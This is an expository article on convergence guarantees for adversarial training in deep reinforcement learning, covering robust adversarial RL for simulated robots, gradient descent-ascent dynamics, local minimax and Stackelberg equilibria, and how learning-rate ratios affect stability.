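# Convergence guarantees for adversarial training in deep reinforcement learning: what local minimax and Stackelberg results can and cannot promise

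## What is adversarial training in reinforcement learning, and why can it fail to settle?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Adversarial training adds a second learner, whose score improves when the first one does badly. Roboticists use it mainly because they train in simulators. A simulated floor never has exactly the same friction as a real one, so a robot whose controller was trained only on the simulated floor may fall over on the real one. The second learner creates difficulties during training, and roboticists hope the controller will then cope with other kinds of difficulty.

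Training of this sort can also cycle instead of settling, because each learner keeps adapting to the other and nothing in the set-up forces this to stop. Since about 2020, researchers have proved that certain algorithms converge to an equilibrium (roughly, a pair of strategies that neither side has reason to change) if training starts close enough to one. How useful such a proof is to someone building a robot depends on details that are easy to miss when the result is described only as "convergence".

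### A walking robot and a learned push

At every time step, a two-legged robot in a simulator receives a *state* $s$ (joint angles and velocities) and responds with an *action* $a$ (torques at the joints). The rule that turns states into actions is its *policy*. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights $\theta$. Each step also has a cost $c$, for example a large one for falling and a small one for walking too slowly. Most papers use rewards instead and call their total over a whole walk the *return*. Reward is cost with the sign flipped, so a low total cost is the same as a high return.

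We now add a force that pushes the robot's feet. If the pushes were random, most would be wasted because they would come when the robot is steady. Instead, a second network, with weights $\psi$, controls the force. It receives the same state, chooses a disturbance $w$, and learns to make the robot's cost as high as possible. The walking policy is the *agent* and the learned push is the *adversary*.

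The formal name for the arrangement is a *zero-sum Markov game*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the two players' actions, and "zero-sum" means that one player's loss is the other's gain. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, write the game in costs. Both players act at the same moment, the simulator draws the next state with probability $P(s' \mid s, a, w)$, and the agent minimises, while the adversary maximises, the quantity

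$$f(\theta,\psi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}c_{k+1}\;\middle|\;\theta,\psi\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes, and the discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, gives later costs less weight.

A bad torque may not lead to a fall until fifty steps later, so it is hard to tell which torques to change. Many algorithms therefore train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the long-run cost of taking given actions in a given state. The policy network is then called the *actor*, and training adjusts its weights to lower the critic's estimate. With an adversary there are two actors, one trained to lower the estimate and the other to raise it. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training safe robot controllers, likens the critic to a judge of the two actors' play. The critic has to learn its estimate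 while both actors are changing.

### The 2017 method

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, pioneered this approach with deep networks. They observed that an error in the simulator acts like an extra force. For example, a floor with more friction than expected affects the robot much as a drag on its feet would. Nobody can list all such errors in advance, and sampling every possible force is infeasible, so they trained an adversary to find the damaging ones. They wanted policies that do well in the worst few per cent of conditions, and the adversary was an efficient way to reach those conditions. It had to keep learning because an agent could overfit to a fixed adversary.

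In terms of cost, their loop runs as follows:

1. Draw random starting weights for both networks.
2. Hold the adversary's weights $\psi$ fixed. Simulate a batch of walks, pass the agent's share of the data to a standard policy optimiser, and change $\theta$ to lower the cost. Do this a set number of times.
3. Hold $\theta$ fixed. Simulate new walks and change $\psi$ to raise the cost, again a set number of times.
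4. Go back to step 2.

Pinto and colleagues describe the alternation as running "until convergence". In their experiments, it ran for 100 rounds on the easiest task and 500 on the others. Solving the game exactly would have taken computation exponential in the size of the action sets, so they designed the loop to move toward the equilibrium but did not prove that it gets there.

They tested it on five simulated bodies, with 50 policies per task from different random seeds. The table shows the best policy's return without an adversary, where higher is better.

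| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | centre of the pendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one leg) | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker (two legs) | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

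The walker improved by 8 per cent and the half-cheetah by 7, while the swimmer and the hopper did very slightly worse. The other results are stronger evidence for the method. Averaged over all 50 seeds, adversarial training gave higher returns on the four harder tasks, and the hopper's results varied much less from seed to seed. The adversarially trained policies also held up better when Pinto and colleagues changed the mass of the torso or the friction of the floor at test time. They did better again when each finished agent was frozen and a new adversary was trained against it, though this test was fairly favourable to them because they had practised against adversaries of the same kind.

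The hopper's adversary learned to push horizontally against the robot's motion in mid-air and, once the foot touched the ground, to push so as to counteract gravity and reduce friction. The strength of the push had to be chosen carefully, because with zero force the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with unlimited force the robot can never walk. Pinto and colleagues warned that even finite forces made learning unstable when they were very large.

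### What became of it

Later experiments supported the warning. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, call the 2017 approach a dominant paradigm but describe its faults. They plotted the states that a simulated walker visited during adversarial training, and in many of them it had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed. A robot that is already falling learns little from another push. They also trained with two critics and used the lower estimate of return, a common way to avoid overestimation. Under attack, the two estimates differed so much that this method consistently underestimated the return.

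Three later methods were designed to fix the instability. One adds noise to the updates, another strengthens the adversary on a hand-made schedule, and a third, from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), starts with an adversary that optimises only loosely and makes it optimise more closely over time. Wu and colleagues compared these with the 2017 method and their own by freezing each trained agent and training a new adversary against it. On a task where a walker must run, the return was 258 ± 50 for the 2017 method, between 229 and 254 for the three later methods, and 300 ± 47 for Wu and colleagues' method. With five seeds and spreads that wide, it is hard to claim that the three later methods improved on the 2017 method on this task.

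Engineers were still using the loop in 2025. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies the same alternation to small unmanned aircraft, with a newer policy optimiser. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot faced constant pushes of up to 30 newtons to its torso from different directions. In ten-second trials, it stayed upright for an average of 9.71 seconds with adversarial training and 8.48 without. A constant push is a useful test, but a much weaker one than the worst push a learned adversary could find.

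*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts the method in a shared library with 16 other robust algorithms. In its tests of individual disturbances, a form of domain randomisation did best under altered physics. It has no adversary and simply varies quantities such as mass and friction at random during training. An algorithm that alternates between training the policy and training an adversary that corrupts its sensor readings did best under faulty observations and faulty actions. Alternating training therefore still works well for some disturbances, but it isn't the obvious first choice for the problem that Pinto and colleagues set out to solve. The lead of robust methods as a group over ordinary ones also shrank as conditions got harder, from 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances to 5.1 under the most severe, on a normalised scale.

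### Gradient descent-ascent on the smallest possible game

An overpowering push and a confused critic are faults that an engineer might hope to fix. Another source of instability survives even with a weak adversary, no critic and no simulator. To see it, reduce training to its core, which is two players taking gradient steps on one function. This is *gradient descent-ascent* (GDA), and according to *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), most methods in this line of work train with some version of it. With a step size $\eta$ common to both players, the updates are

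$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta_k,\psi_k),\qquad \psi_{k+1}=\psi_k+\eta\,\nabla_\psi f(\theta_k,\psi_k).$$

Each player moves as if the other were about to stand still. (Giving the players different step sizes changes the picture a good deal, and much of the later theory is about the ratio.)

Now suppose each player has a single parameter and the cost is $f(x,y)=xy$, where $x$ is how far the robot leans to the right and $y$ is how hard the adversary pushes to the right. Pushing in the direction of the lean raises the cost, and pushing against it lowers the cost. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$, where the robot is upright and the adversary doesn't push, because if either player stays at zero, the other can't change the cost.

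Start at $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$ and let both players update at the same time. The rule becomes

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-0.1\,y_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+0.1\,x_k,$$

and the first few points are $(1,\,0.1)$, $(0.99,\,0.2)$ and $(0.97,\,0.299)$. The adversary learns to push right because the robot leans right. The robot then learns to lean left, the adversary changes sides, and the chase goes on. For the distance from equilibrium, square and add:

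$$x_{k+1}^2+y_{k+1}^2=(x_k-0.1y_k)^2+(y_k+0.1x_k)^2=1.01\,(x_k^2+y_k^2).$$

The cross terms cancel, so every step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1.01}\approx 1.005$. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50}\approx 1.64$. The players complete a lap about every 63 steps. A smaller step size $\eta$ slows the outward spiral but can't reverse it, because each step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, which exceeds 1 for every $\eta$ above zero.

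Taking turns, as in the 2017 loop, helps only partly. If $x$ moves first and $y$ responds to the new $x$, the distance stays between about 0.97 and 1.03 forever, so the players never converge. The 2017 loop also allows several updates per turn, and in this game the distance again grows without limit if each player takes twenty or more steps of 0.1 per turn.

Unlike $xy$, a real cost function has curvature that may damp the rotation. For example, penalizing extreme behaviour on both sides could give $f=xy+\tfrac12x^2-\tfrac12y^2$. Each simultaneous step then shrinks the distance to the origin by a factor of about 0.906, so after 100 steps from $(1,0)$ the distance is about 0.00005. An engineer can't tell by looking at a neural network's cost function whether it resembles the damped or the undamped game near a given point. Wang and colleagues report that, in practice, naive adversarial training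 can oscillate severely and never converge.

### What "converged" can mean

A report that adversarial training converged may mean only that the parameters stopped moving, which can happen even when the players could still do better. In the game $xy$, for example, halving the step size after every update brings the players to a halt near $(0.99,\,0.20)$ because the steps shrink too quickly, although both players would still gain by moving.

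A stronger claim is that the parameters stopped at an equilibrium. The first claim doesn't imply this, even with a constant step size, because GDA stops only where both gradients are zero, and such a *critical point* need not be an equilibrium. *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (Fiez and Ratliff, 2020) reviews earlier results in which GDA with equal learning rates settles at points that are equilibria in neither of the two standard senses. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a set of benchmark tasks for robust reinforcement learning, gives the same warning about the 2017 method.

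Often the only evidence that training has settled is that the return levelled off. Pinto and colleagues plotted return against training rounds, as most experimental papers do, but this curve can be flat even if the parameters never settle. In the undamped game, the cost swings between roughly −0.9 and 0.7 during the first lap, yet its average over the lap is about −0.03. A plot smoothed over 63 steps would look nearly flat while the players spiralled outwards.

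The theorems are about both players' parameters, written $z_k=(\theta_k,\psi_k)$ after $k$ updates. Convergence to an equilibrium $z^*$ is *asymptotic* if the distance $\lVert z_k-z^*\rVert$ tends to zero as $k$ grows. This doesn't limit how many updates it takes to get within a useful distance of $z^*$, so a bound on that number requires a separate result about the rate. With real robots or simulators, the gradients are estimated from a finite batch of walks, so at a constant step size the parameters usually keep fluctuating around $z^*$.

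The *basin of attraction* of $z^*$ is the set of starting points $z_0$ from which training converges to it. Convergence is *global* if the basin contains every possible starting point, as it does in the damped game. It is *local* if the basin contains some small ball around $z^*$. For example, with one player, gradient descent on $(\theta^2-1)^2$ with small steps converges to $1$ from starting points near $1$ and to $-1$ from starting points near $-1$, so convergence to each point is local but not global.

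Fiez and Ratliff's main guarantee for GDA and Wang and colleagues' guarantee for their safety method are both local. A local guarantee covers only starting points inside some ball, and by itself it doesn't specify the radius, which could be large or tiny. The 2017 loop starts from random weights, and a local theorem gives no reason to expect those weights to lie inside the ball.

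## What counts as an equilibrium when both players are neural networks?

A local theorem guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium if it starts near one, so the guarantee is only as useful as the equilibrium. The two main kinds are Nash equilibria, where the agent does as well as it can against a fixed adversary, and minimax points, where it does the same against an adversary that will respond to its choice. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, define both kinds, first over all parameters and then over nearby ones only.

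### Standing still or responding

At a *global Nash equilibrium* $(\theta^*,\psi^*)$, neither player can gain by switching to any other parameters while the opponent keeps its own. For all $\theta$ and $\psi$,

$$f(\theta^*,\psi)\;\le\; f(\theta^*,\psi^*)\;\le\; f(\theta,\psi^*).$$

This suits games in which both players choose at once. Jin and colleagues argue that adversarial training is not such a game, because one player picks a model and the other then picks the disturbance that hurts this particular model most. What matters to the agent is then its worst-case cost, $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\psi} f(\theta,\psi)$. A *global minimax point* pairs the agent that has the lowest worst-case cost with a disturbance that produces that cost:

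$$f(\theta^*,\psi)\;\le\; f(\theta^*,\psi^*)\;\le\; \max_{\psi'} f(\theta,\psi').$$

The adversary's half of the condition is unchanged. The agent may still try any other $\theta$, but the adversary may then switch to its best reply.

The order of play can matter a great deal. Suppose each player picks an angle and the cost is $\sin(x+y)$. If the agent commits to $x$ first, the adversary can always choose $y$ to make the cost 1. If the adversary commits first, the agent can always make it −1. There is no Nash equilibrium, because wherever the players stand, at least one of them gains by moving. Game theorists call the player that commits first the *leader* and the other the *follower*, and a global minimax point is a *Stackelberg equilibrium* with the agent as leader. (Some methods let the adversary lead instead.)

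Finding either kind of global point is NP-hard in general, so theorists use local versions instead. At a *local Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by making a change of size at most $\delta$, for some small $\delta > 0$, while the other player stays fixed.

A local version of the minimax point also needs a limit on the adversary's reply, and it isn't obvious what the limit should be. Jin and colleagues let it depend on the size of the agent's change. A point is a *local minimax point* if there are a $\delta_0>0$ and a function $h$, with $h(\delta)\to 0$ as $\delta\to 0$, such that for every $\delta\le\delta_0$ and all $\theta,\psi$ within $\delta$ of $\theta^*,\psi^*$,

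$$f(\theta^*,\psi)\;\le\; f(\theta^*,\psi^*)\;\le\; \max_{\lVert\psi'-\psi^*\rVert\le h(\delta)} f(\theta,\psi').$$

If the agent makes a change of size $\delta$, the adversary can reply with a change of size $h(\delta)$. The reply can be much larger than the agent's change, but $h(\delta)$ must go to zero as $\delta$ does. Setting $h=0$ holds the adversary fixed, as the definition of local Nash equilibrium does when it tests the agent's changes, so every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point.

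*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2022) gives an equivalent definition that is easier to picture. The adversary can move only within a radius $\epsilon$ of $\psi^*$, and the highest cost it can reach there is the local worst case. At a local minimax point, $\psi^*$ is a local best response and, for every small enough $\epsilon$, $\theta^*$ is a local minimum of the local worst case. The region in which $\theta^*$ is the minimum may shrink as $\epsilon$ does. If it doesn't have to shrink, and $f$ is continuous, the point is a local Nash equilibrium.

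The cost $f=xy-\tfrac12x^2$, where $x$ is again the robot's lean and $y$ the push, has a local minimax point at the origin. If the adversary can change its push from zero by up to $\epsilon$, the worst-case cost is $\epsilon|x|-\tfrac12x^2$, which is at least zero only while $|x|\le 2\epsilon$. An adversary that can change its push by 0.01 therefore deters only leans of up to 0.02. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because any lean lowers the cost when the push is frozen at zero.

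### The second-order test

Nobody could check these inequalities directly for a network with thousands of weights, but derivatives give a more practical test. It uses three matrices of second derivatives of $f$: $A$, taken in the agent's weights; $B$, taken in the adversary's weights (the adversary's *Hessian*); and $C$, the mixed second derivatives, which measure how the agent's slope changes when the adversary moves. A matrix is *positive definite* ($\succ 0$) if the function curves upward in every direction and *negative definite* ($\prec 0$) if it curves downward in every direction.

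At a *strict local Nash equilibrium*, both gradients are zero, $A\succ0$ and $B\prec0$. At a *strict local minimax point*, both gradients are zero and

$$B\prec 0,\qquad S=A-CB^{-1}C^{\top}\succ 0.$$

The matrix $S$ is the *Schur complement*. To see where it comes from, let the agent move by a small $u$ and the adversary by a small $v$. Since both gradients are zero, the cost changes by approximately

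$$\tfrac12u^{\top}Au+u^{\top}Cv+\tfrac12v^{\top}Bv.$$

Because $B$ is negative definite, the adversary has a single best reply, $v=-B^{-1}C^{\top}u$. Substituting it gives $\tfrac12u^{\top}Su$. So $A$ is the curvature the agent faces if the adversary keeps $v$ fixed, and $S$ is the curvature when the adversary plays its best reply.

Every strict local Nash equilibrium passes this test. If $B$ is negative definite, then $-CB^{-1}C^{\top}$ is positive semidefinite, so $S$ is at least as large as $A$, which is positive definite. This inequality reflects the fact that the adversary's reply can only raise the agent's cost.

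A strict local minimax point need not be a Nash equilibrium, as Jin and colleagues show with $f=-x^2+5xy-y^2$ at the origin. Both gradients are zero there, and $A=-2$, $B=-2$ and $C=5$, so $S=-2+12.5=10.5$. The origin is therefore a strict local minimax point, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because $A$ is negative. If the agent leans by 0.1 while the adversary's push stays at zero, the cost falls by 0.01. But the adversary's best reply to that lean is a push of 0.25, which raises the cost to 0.0525, above the zero cost of staying upright.

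Fiez and Ratliff call strict local minimax points *differential Stackelberg equilibria*. They cite earlier proofs that in almost all zero-sum games with smooth costs, every local equilibrium is strict. "Almost all" refers to the set of all smooth cost functions. The costs that a particular pair of networks can produce are a special family within that set, and they could all be exceptions, so the proofs don't guarantee that a theorem about strict points covers the local equilibria of games between those networks.

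### Equilibria that don't exist

A global minimax point exists whenever $f$ is continuous and both players' parameters range over closed, bounded sets. Capping the size of a network's weights meets the second condition. These conditions don't guarantee a Nash equilibrium, as $\sin(x+y)$ showed, or a local minimax point.

Jin and colleagues prove the last claim with $f=y^2-2xy$, with $x$ and $y$ both between −1 and 1. The cost curves upward in $y$, so the adversary's local best responses are at the ends, $y=1$ and $y=-1$. Against $y=1$ the cost is $1-2x$, which the agent can lower by raising $x$, and against $y=-1$ it is $1+2x$, which the agent can lower by reducing $x$. The agent can keep lowering its cost as long as either attack remains a local best response, so there is no local minimax point. The global minimax points are at $x=0$, where both attacks give a cost of 1. From there, an agent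 that reacts only to $y=1$ would move to $x=0.1$ and cut the cost to 0.8, but $y=-1$ would then give a cost of 1.2.

In ordinary minimisation, a global minimum is always a local one too, but a global minimax point need not be a local minimax point. Suppose the agent chooses $x$ between −1 and 1 to minimise $f=0.2xy-\cos y$, while the attacker chooses $y$ between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$ to maximise it. The global minimax points are $(0,\pi)$ and $(0,-\pi)$. The agent's gradient at $(0,\pi)$ is $0.2\pi\approx0.63$, so this isn't a critical point, and gradient training that started there would leave. The agent would lower $x$ to its limit of −1, where the attack near $y=\pi$ causes a loss of only 0.39 but the attack near $y=-\pi$ causes a loss of 1.65. Training would have raised the agent's worst-case loss from 1, the lowest possible, to the highest possible.

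In both games, the adversary has two separate attacks, and a local method accounts for only one. Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point is also a local one if every locally best attack is also globally best and the cost function curves strictly downward around it. This is a strong assumption for a learned adversary, which may well have one way of tripping a robot and a quite different way of toppling it.

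### Quadratic and degenerate games

Near a critical point, a smooth cost function is approximately quadratic, so theorists often use quadratic games as stand-ins for neural ones. Zhang and colleagues worked out the equilibria of all quadratic games with unbounded parameters and found that these games have properties that other games can lack. For example, every local minimax point is also a global one. The table lists three other properties and, for each, a game from their paper that lacks it. A *maximin* point is the counterpart of a minimax point when the adversary commits first.

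| True of every quadratic game | False for |
|---|---|
| If global minimax and global maximin points both exist, so does a global Nash equilibrium | $\tfrac14x^4-\tfrac12x^2+xy$ |
| If a local minimax point exists, so does a global one | $x^3-x-y^2$ |
| If a global minimax point exists, so does a local one | $-\tfrac14y^4+\tfrac12y^2-xy$ |

A quadratic approximation reliably describes what happens very near a point, but it is a poor guide to how good that point is overall.

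Zhang and colleagues also studied *degenerate* points, where the adversary's Hessian has a direction with no curvature, so $B^{-1}$ doesn't exist and $S$ can't be computed. They note that this may happen in real applications. At such a point, second derivatives may not determine whether the point is local minimax. In their example $f=-x^2+xy^3$, the origin has $A=-2$, $B=0$ and $C=0$, which suggests that the agent would gain by moving. But the local worst case is $\epsilon^3|x|-x^2$, which is positive for small nonzero $x$, so the origin is a local minimax point. The game $f=-x^2$, in which the adversary has no influence, has the same second derivatives at the origin, but its origin is not a local minimax point.

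Their replacement test first sorts the directions in which the agent can move. If the local worst case rises in proportion to the size of the move, as it does in $-x^2+xy^3$, the direction needs no further check. Curvature matters only where that slope is zero, and the test may then need derivatives higher than the second. The test is useful in theory but would be hard to apply to a trained network.

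### From policies to network weights

Some games have a good equilibrium when the players can choose any policy, but not when they must choose network weights. For example, a zero-sum Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a *value* if policies may randomise. The agent can guarantee an expected cost no higher than this number, and the adversary can guarantee one no lower. One can solve such a game state by state if a policy has separate action probabilities for every state. But a network uses the same weights in all states, so an update that improves a robot's response to a push in mid-air may worsen its response on the ground.

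The network may also be unable to represent the equilibrium policy. In the game $\sin(x+y)$, suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between $x=0$ and $x=\pi$. Its expected loss is $\tfrac12\sin y+\tfrac12\sin(y+\pi)=0$ for every $y$. The adversary can also guarantee 0 by randomizing in the same way, so the value of the game is 0. But many policy networks are deterministic, including those in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020). Such a network can choose only one angle, so its worst-case loss is 1. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't help. If the only weight is the angle itself, averaging $0$ and $\pi$ gives another single angle, $\pi/2$.

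Even a network that can represent every policy may create new points where training gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues start from the game $xy$, whose only critical point is the origin. Suppose the robot's lean is the cube of its weight, $x=w^3$. Every lean is still available, but the cost is now $w^3y$ and its gradients are $3w^2y$ and $w^3$. Both are zero whenever $w=0$, so $w=0$, $y=1$ is a critical point. It is *spurious* as a local equilibrium, meaning that it is neither a local Nash equilibrium nor a local minimax point, because the adversary is pushing right and the robot would gain by leaning left even if the push changed slightly. It is still a global minimax point, because an adversary that could switch sides would raise the cost of leaning either way.

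### Mixing over several networks

Kamalaruban and colleagues tried to repair this by replacing each player's network with a probability distribution over networks. In costs, the agent chooses a distribution $p$ and the adversary a distribution $q$ to solve

$$\min_{p}\max_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p,\;\psi\sim q}\left[f(\theta,\psi)\right].$$

This average is linear in $p$ and in $q$, however irregular $f$ is as a function of the weights. If $f$ is continuous and the sets of weights are closed and bounded, a classical theorem that Jin and colleagues cite then guarantees that a *mixed Nash equilibrium* exists, and the order in which the players commit no longer matters.

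Even when such an equilibrium exists, it may be hard to find. Jin and colleagues show that an equal mixture of finitely many networks can come arbitrarily close to the game's value, but their bound on the number of networks grows in proportion to the number of weights in the adversary's network. The bound may be pessimistic, since two angles were enough for $\sin(x+y)$. Choosing the networks also means finding a global minimax point of a larger game, which is the NP-hard problem again.

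Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore sample instead of solving. Their algorithm adds random noise to every gradient step, a technique called *Langevin dynamics*:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta_k,\psi)+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\sigma\,\xi_k,$$

where $\xi_k$ is a standard normal vector and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The adversary does the same with the sign of its gradient flipped. Each player takes several noisy steps against a fixed copy of the other, keeps a running average of its weights and then moves part of the way towards that average. The noise is meant to make the weights wander over a distribution of good networks. At the end, though, the algorithm returns only the last pair of networks, so the user never gets a mixture. Kamalaruban and colleagues claim only that sampling makes training more stable, and leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better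 thing to aim for.

One of their test games has the cost $xy-x^2y^2$. Its Nash equilibrium is the origin, with cost 0, but every point on the curve $xy=\tfrac12$ is also critical, with cost $\tfrac14$. They prove that gradient descent-ascent with very small steps ends on this curve if it starts with $xy>\tfrac12$. Their noisy algorithm drifts away from the curve on average, though slowly. With a step size of 0.01 and a start at $x=y\approx0.71$, their formula gives a drop of about 0.000005 in the expected value of $xy$ after two updates.

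Kamalaruban and colleagues describe the points on the curve as non-equilibria, which is correct only if "equilibrium" means Nash equilibrium. If the agent changes $x$ slightly, the adversary can adjust $y$ to bring $xy$ back to $\tfrac12$ and the cost back to $\tfrac14$. The points inside the permitted range are therefore local minimax points by Jin and colleagues' definition, though they are not strict because $S=0$. The agent could still cut its worst-case cost to zero by moving all the way to $x=0$.

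On simulated robots, Kamalaruban and colleagues blended 90 per cent of the agent's action with 10 per cent of the adversary's and report that their method consistently beat existing ones. They also ran the noisy updates without an adversary, and the resulting policies did as well as or better than those trained with an adversary but no noise. Noise alone therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, which makes it hard to credit mixed equilibria.

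## When does gradient descent-ascent converge to a local minimax point?

Near a critical point, gradient descent-ascent can spiral away from a strict local minimax point or settle at a point where the adversary's reply is its worst instead of its best. Both problems usually disappear if the adversary learns fast enough compared with the agent. The required ratio of their learning rates depends on the eigenvalues of a single matrix.

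### τ-GDA and its Jacobian

Give the agent a step size $\eta$ and the adversary a step size $\tau\eta$:

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta_k,\psi_k),\qquad \psi_{k+1}=\psi_k+\tau\eta\,\nabla_\psi f(\theta_k,\psi_k).$$

This is τ-GDA, where $\tau$ is the *timescale ratio*. Jin and colleagues point out that, for small steps, it is essentially equivalent to taking one agent step and then $\tau$ adversary steps. An engineer can therefore set the ratio through the learning rates or the number of adversary updates per agent update.

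Let $e_k=z_k-z^*$ be the error after $k$ updates. Close to a critical point the gradients are approximately linear in the error, so

$$e_{k+1}\approx(I-\eta J_\tau)\,e_k,\qquad J_\tau=\begin{pmatrix}A & C\\ -\tau C^{\top} & -\tau B\end{pmatrix},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same second-derivative matrices as in the test for a strict local minimax point. The matrix $J_\tau$ is the *Jacobian* of the updates.

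An eigenvalue of $J_\tau$ is a number $\lambda$, possibly complex, such that $J_\tau v=\lambda v$ for some nonzero vector $v$. Each update multiplies an error along $v$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. The error shrinks if $|1-\eta\lambda|^2=1-2\eta\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)+\eta^2|\lambda|^2$ is below 1, which means

$$0<\eta<\frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)}{|\lambda|^2}.$$

The real part of $\lambda$ acts as damping and the imaginary part as rotation. If every eigenvalue has a positive real part, some small step size satisfies this condition for all of them. The point is then *stable*, meaning that training converges to it from any start that is close enough, because the terms the linear approximation omits are much smaller than the error. If some eigenvalue has a negative real part, no step size satisfies the condition. In the game $xy$, the eigenvalues are $\pm i\sqrt\tau$, so there is no damping, and changing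 the ratio can't stop the outward spiral.

When each player has one parameter, $J_\tau$ has two rows, and both eigenvalues have positive real parts exactly when its trace and determinant are positive. These are

$$\mathrm{tr}\,J_\tau=A-\tau B,\qquad \det J_\tau=\tau\,(C^2-AB).$$

### One good point that repels and one bad point that attracts

In the game $f=-x^2+3xy-\tfrac12y^2$, $x$ is again the robot's lean and $y$ the push. At the origin $A=-2$, $B=-1$ and $C=3$, so $S=-2+9=7$ and the origin is a strict local minimax point. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because leaning would lower $f$ if the push stayed at zero. GDA updates the lean as if the push were fixed, so convergence depends on how quickly the push responds. The trace is $\tau-2$ and the determinant is $7\tau$, so the origin is stable only for $\tau$ above 2. With equal learning rates ($\tau=1$), the eigenvalues are about $-0.5\pm2.6i$,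 and training spirals away from the origin.

Now take $f=x^2+3xy+\tfrac12y^2$. With the robot upright, the cost is $\tfrac12y^2$, so $y=0$ is the adversary's least damaging choice. The trace is now $2-\tau$ and the determinant is still $7\tau$, so training converges to the origin whenever $\tau$ is below 2.

The agent's quick reaction holds the adversary at its worst reply. If the push drifts slightly to the right, the agent leans left, towards $x=-1.5y$. At that lean, the adversary's gradient $3x+y$ equals $-3.5y$, which brings the push back to zero. If the adversary learns more than twice as fast as the agent, the push moves away from zero before the lean builds up.

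(The origin of the second game would count as an equilibrium if the adversary were the leader. That is little comfort to someone who wants a robust agent, because once the agent is frozen, every small push raises its cost.)

With more parameters, a stable point need not be an equilibrium under either order of play. Fiez and Ratliff constructed such a point in a game with two parameters per player. Its eigenvalues have positive real parts for ratios between ½ and 2. The game also has two strict local Nash equilibria. In runs from the same starting point with an agent step of 0.0005, training converged to the spurious point with $\tau=0.75$, circled it with $\tau=2$, and went to a nearby Nash equilibrium with $\tau=5$ or $\tau=12$.

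### The price of a large ratio

In the first game at $\tau=4$, the trace is 2 and the determinant is 28, so the eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2-2\lambda+28=0$ and are $1\pm i\sqrt{27}$. Their squared size is 28, so the agent's step must be below $2/28=1/14$. The table repeats the calculation for other ratios. The last column gives the long-run number of updates needed to cut the error by a factor of 1000 with the best constant step for each ratio.

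| Ratio τ | Eigenvalues | Limit on the agent's step | Updates per thousandfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±3.74i | no step works | – |
| 4 | 1 ± 5.20i | 0.071 | about 380 |
| 10 | 4 ± 7.35i | 0.114 | about 53 |
| 32 | 14 and 16 | 0.125 | about 3 |
| 100 | 7.76 and 90.2 | 0.022 | about 40 |
| 1000 | 7.06 and 991 | 0.002 | about 485 |

Raising the ratio $\tau$ helps at first because damping replaces rotation. Raising it beyond about 32 hurts, because one eigenvalue then grows roughly in proportion to $\tau$ and the step has to shrink to match. At $\tau=100$ the agent's step limit is about 0.022, under a third of the limit at $\tau=4$. The adversary's step is then about 2.2, and any longer step would make it overshoot its best reply by more each time. In general, a fast adversary can't take steps much longer than $2/|B|$, which limits the agent's steps to about $2/(\tau|B|)$.

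So an engineer who sets a very large ratio to be safe makes the agent learn slowly. The results in the table are also better than an engineer could expect in practice, because they use the best step size for each ratio, and finding it requires knowing the eigenvalues.

### Equal rates, then infinitely unequal ones

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* that, with equal learning rates, every strict local Nash equilibrium is stable if the step is small enough. The trace formula explains this in the two-parameter case, since each player's own curvature adds damping when $A$ is positive and $B$ is negative. The same reasoning works for any ratio of learning rates, and Jin and colleagues extended the result to cover them.

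Daskalakis and Panageas also showed that GDA can converge to other points. Their example is the origin of

$$f=-\tfrac18x^2-\tfrac12y^2+\tfrac{6}{10}xy,$$

which is stable but not a local Nash equilibrium. They counted this against GDA. By the test that came later it is a success, since $S=-0.25+0.36=0.11$ and the origin is therefore a strict local minimax point. The second game above is a real failure at equal rates.

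Another of their theorems shows that if the step size is below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradients change, the starting points from which GDA converges to an unstable critical point have zero total volume. Random initial weights therefore almost surely avoid those starting points, but training may still cycle or diverge instead of converging to a stable point.

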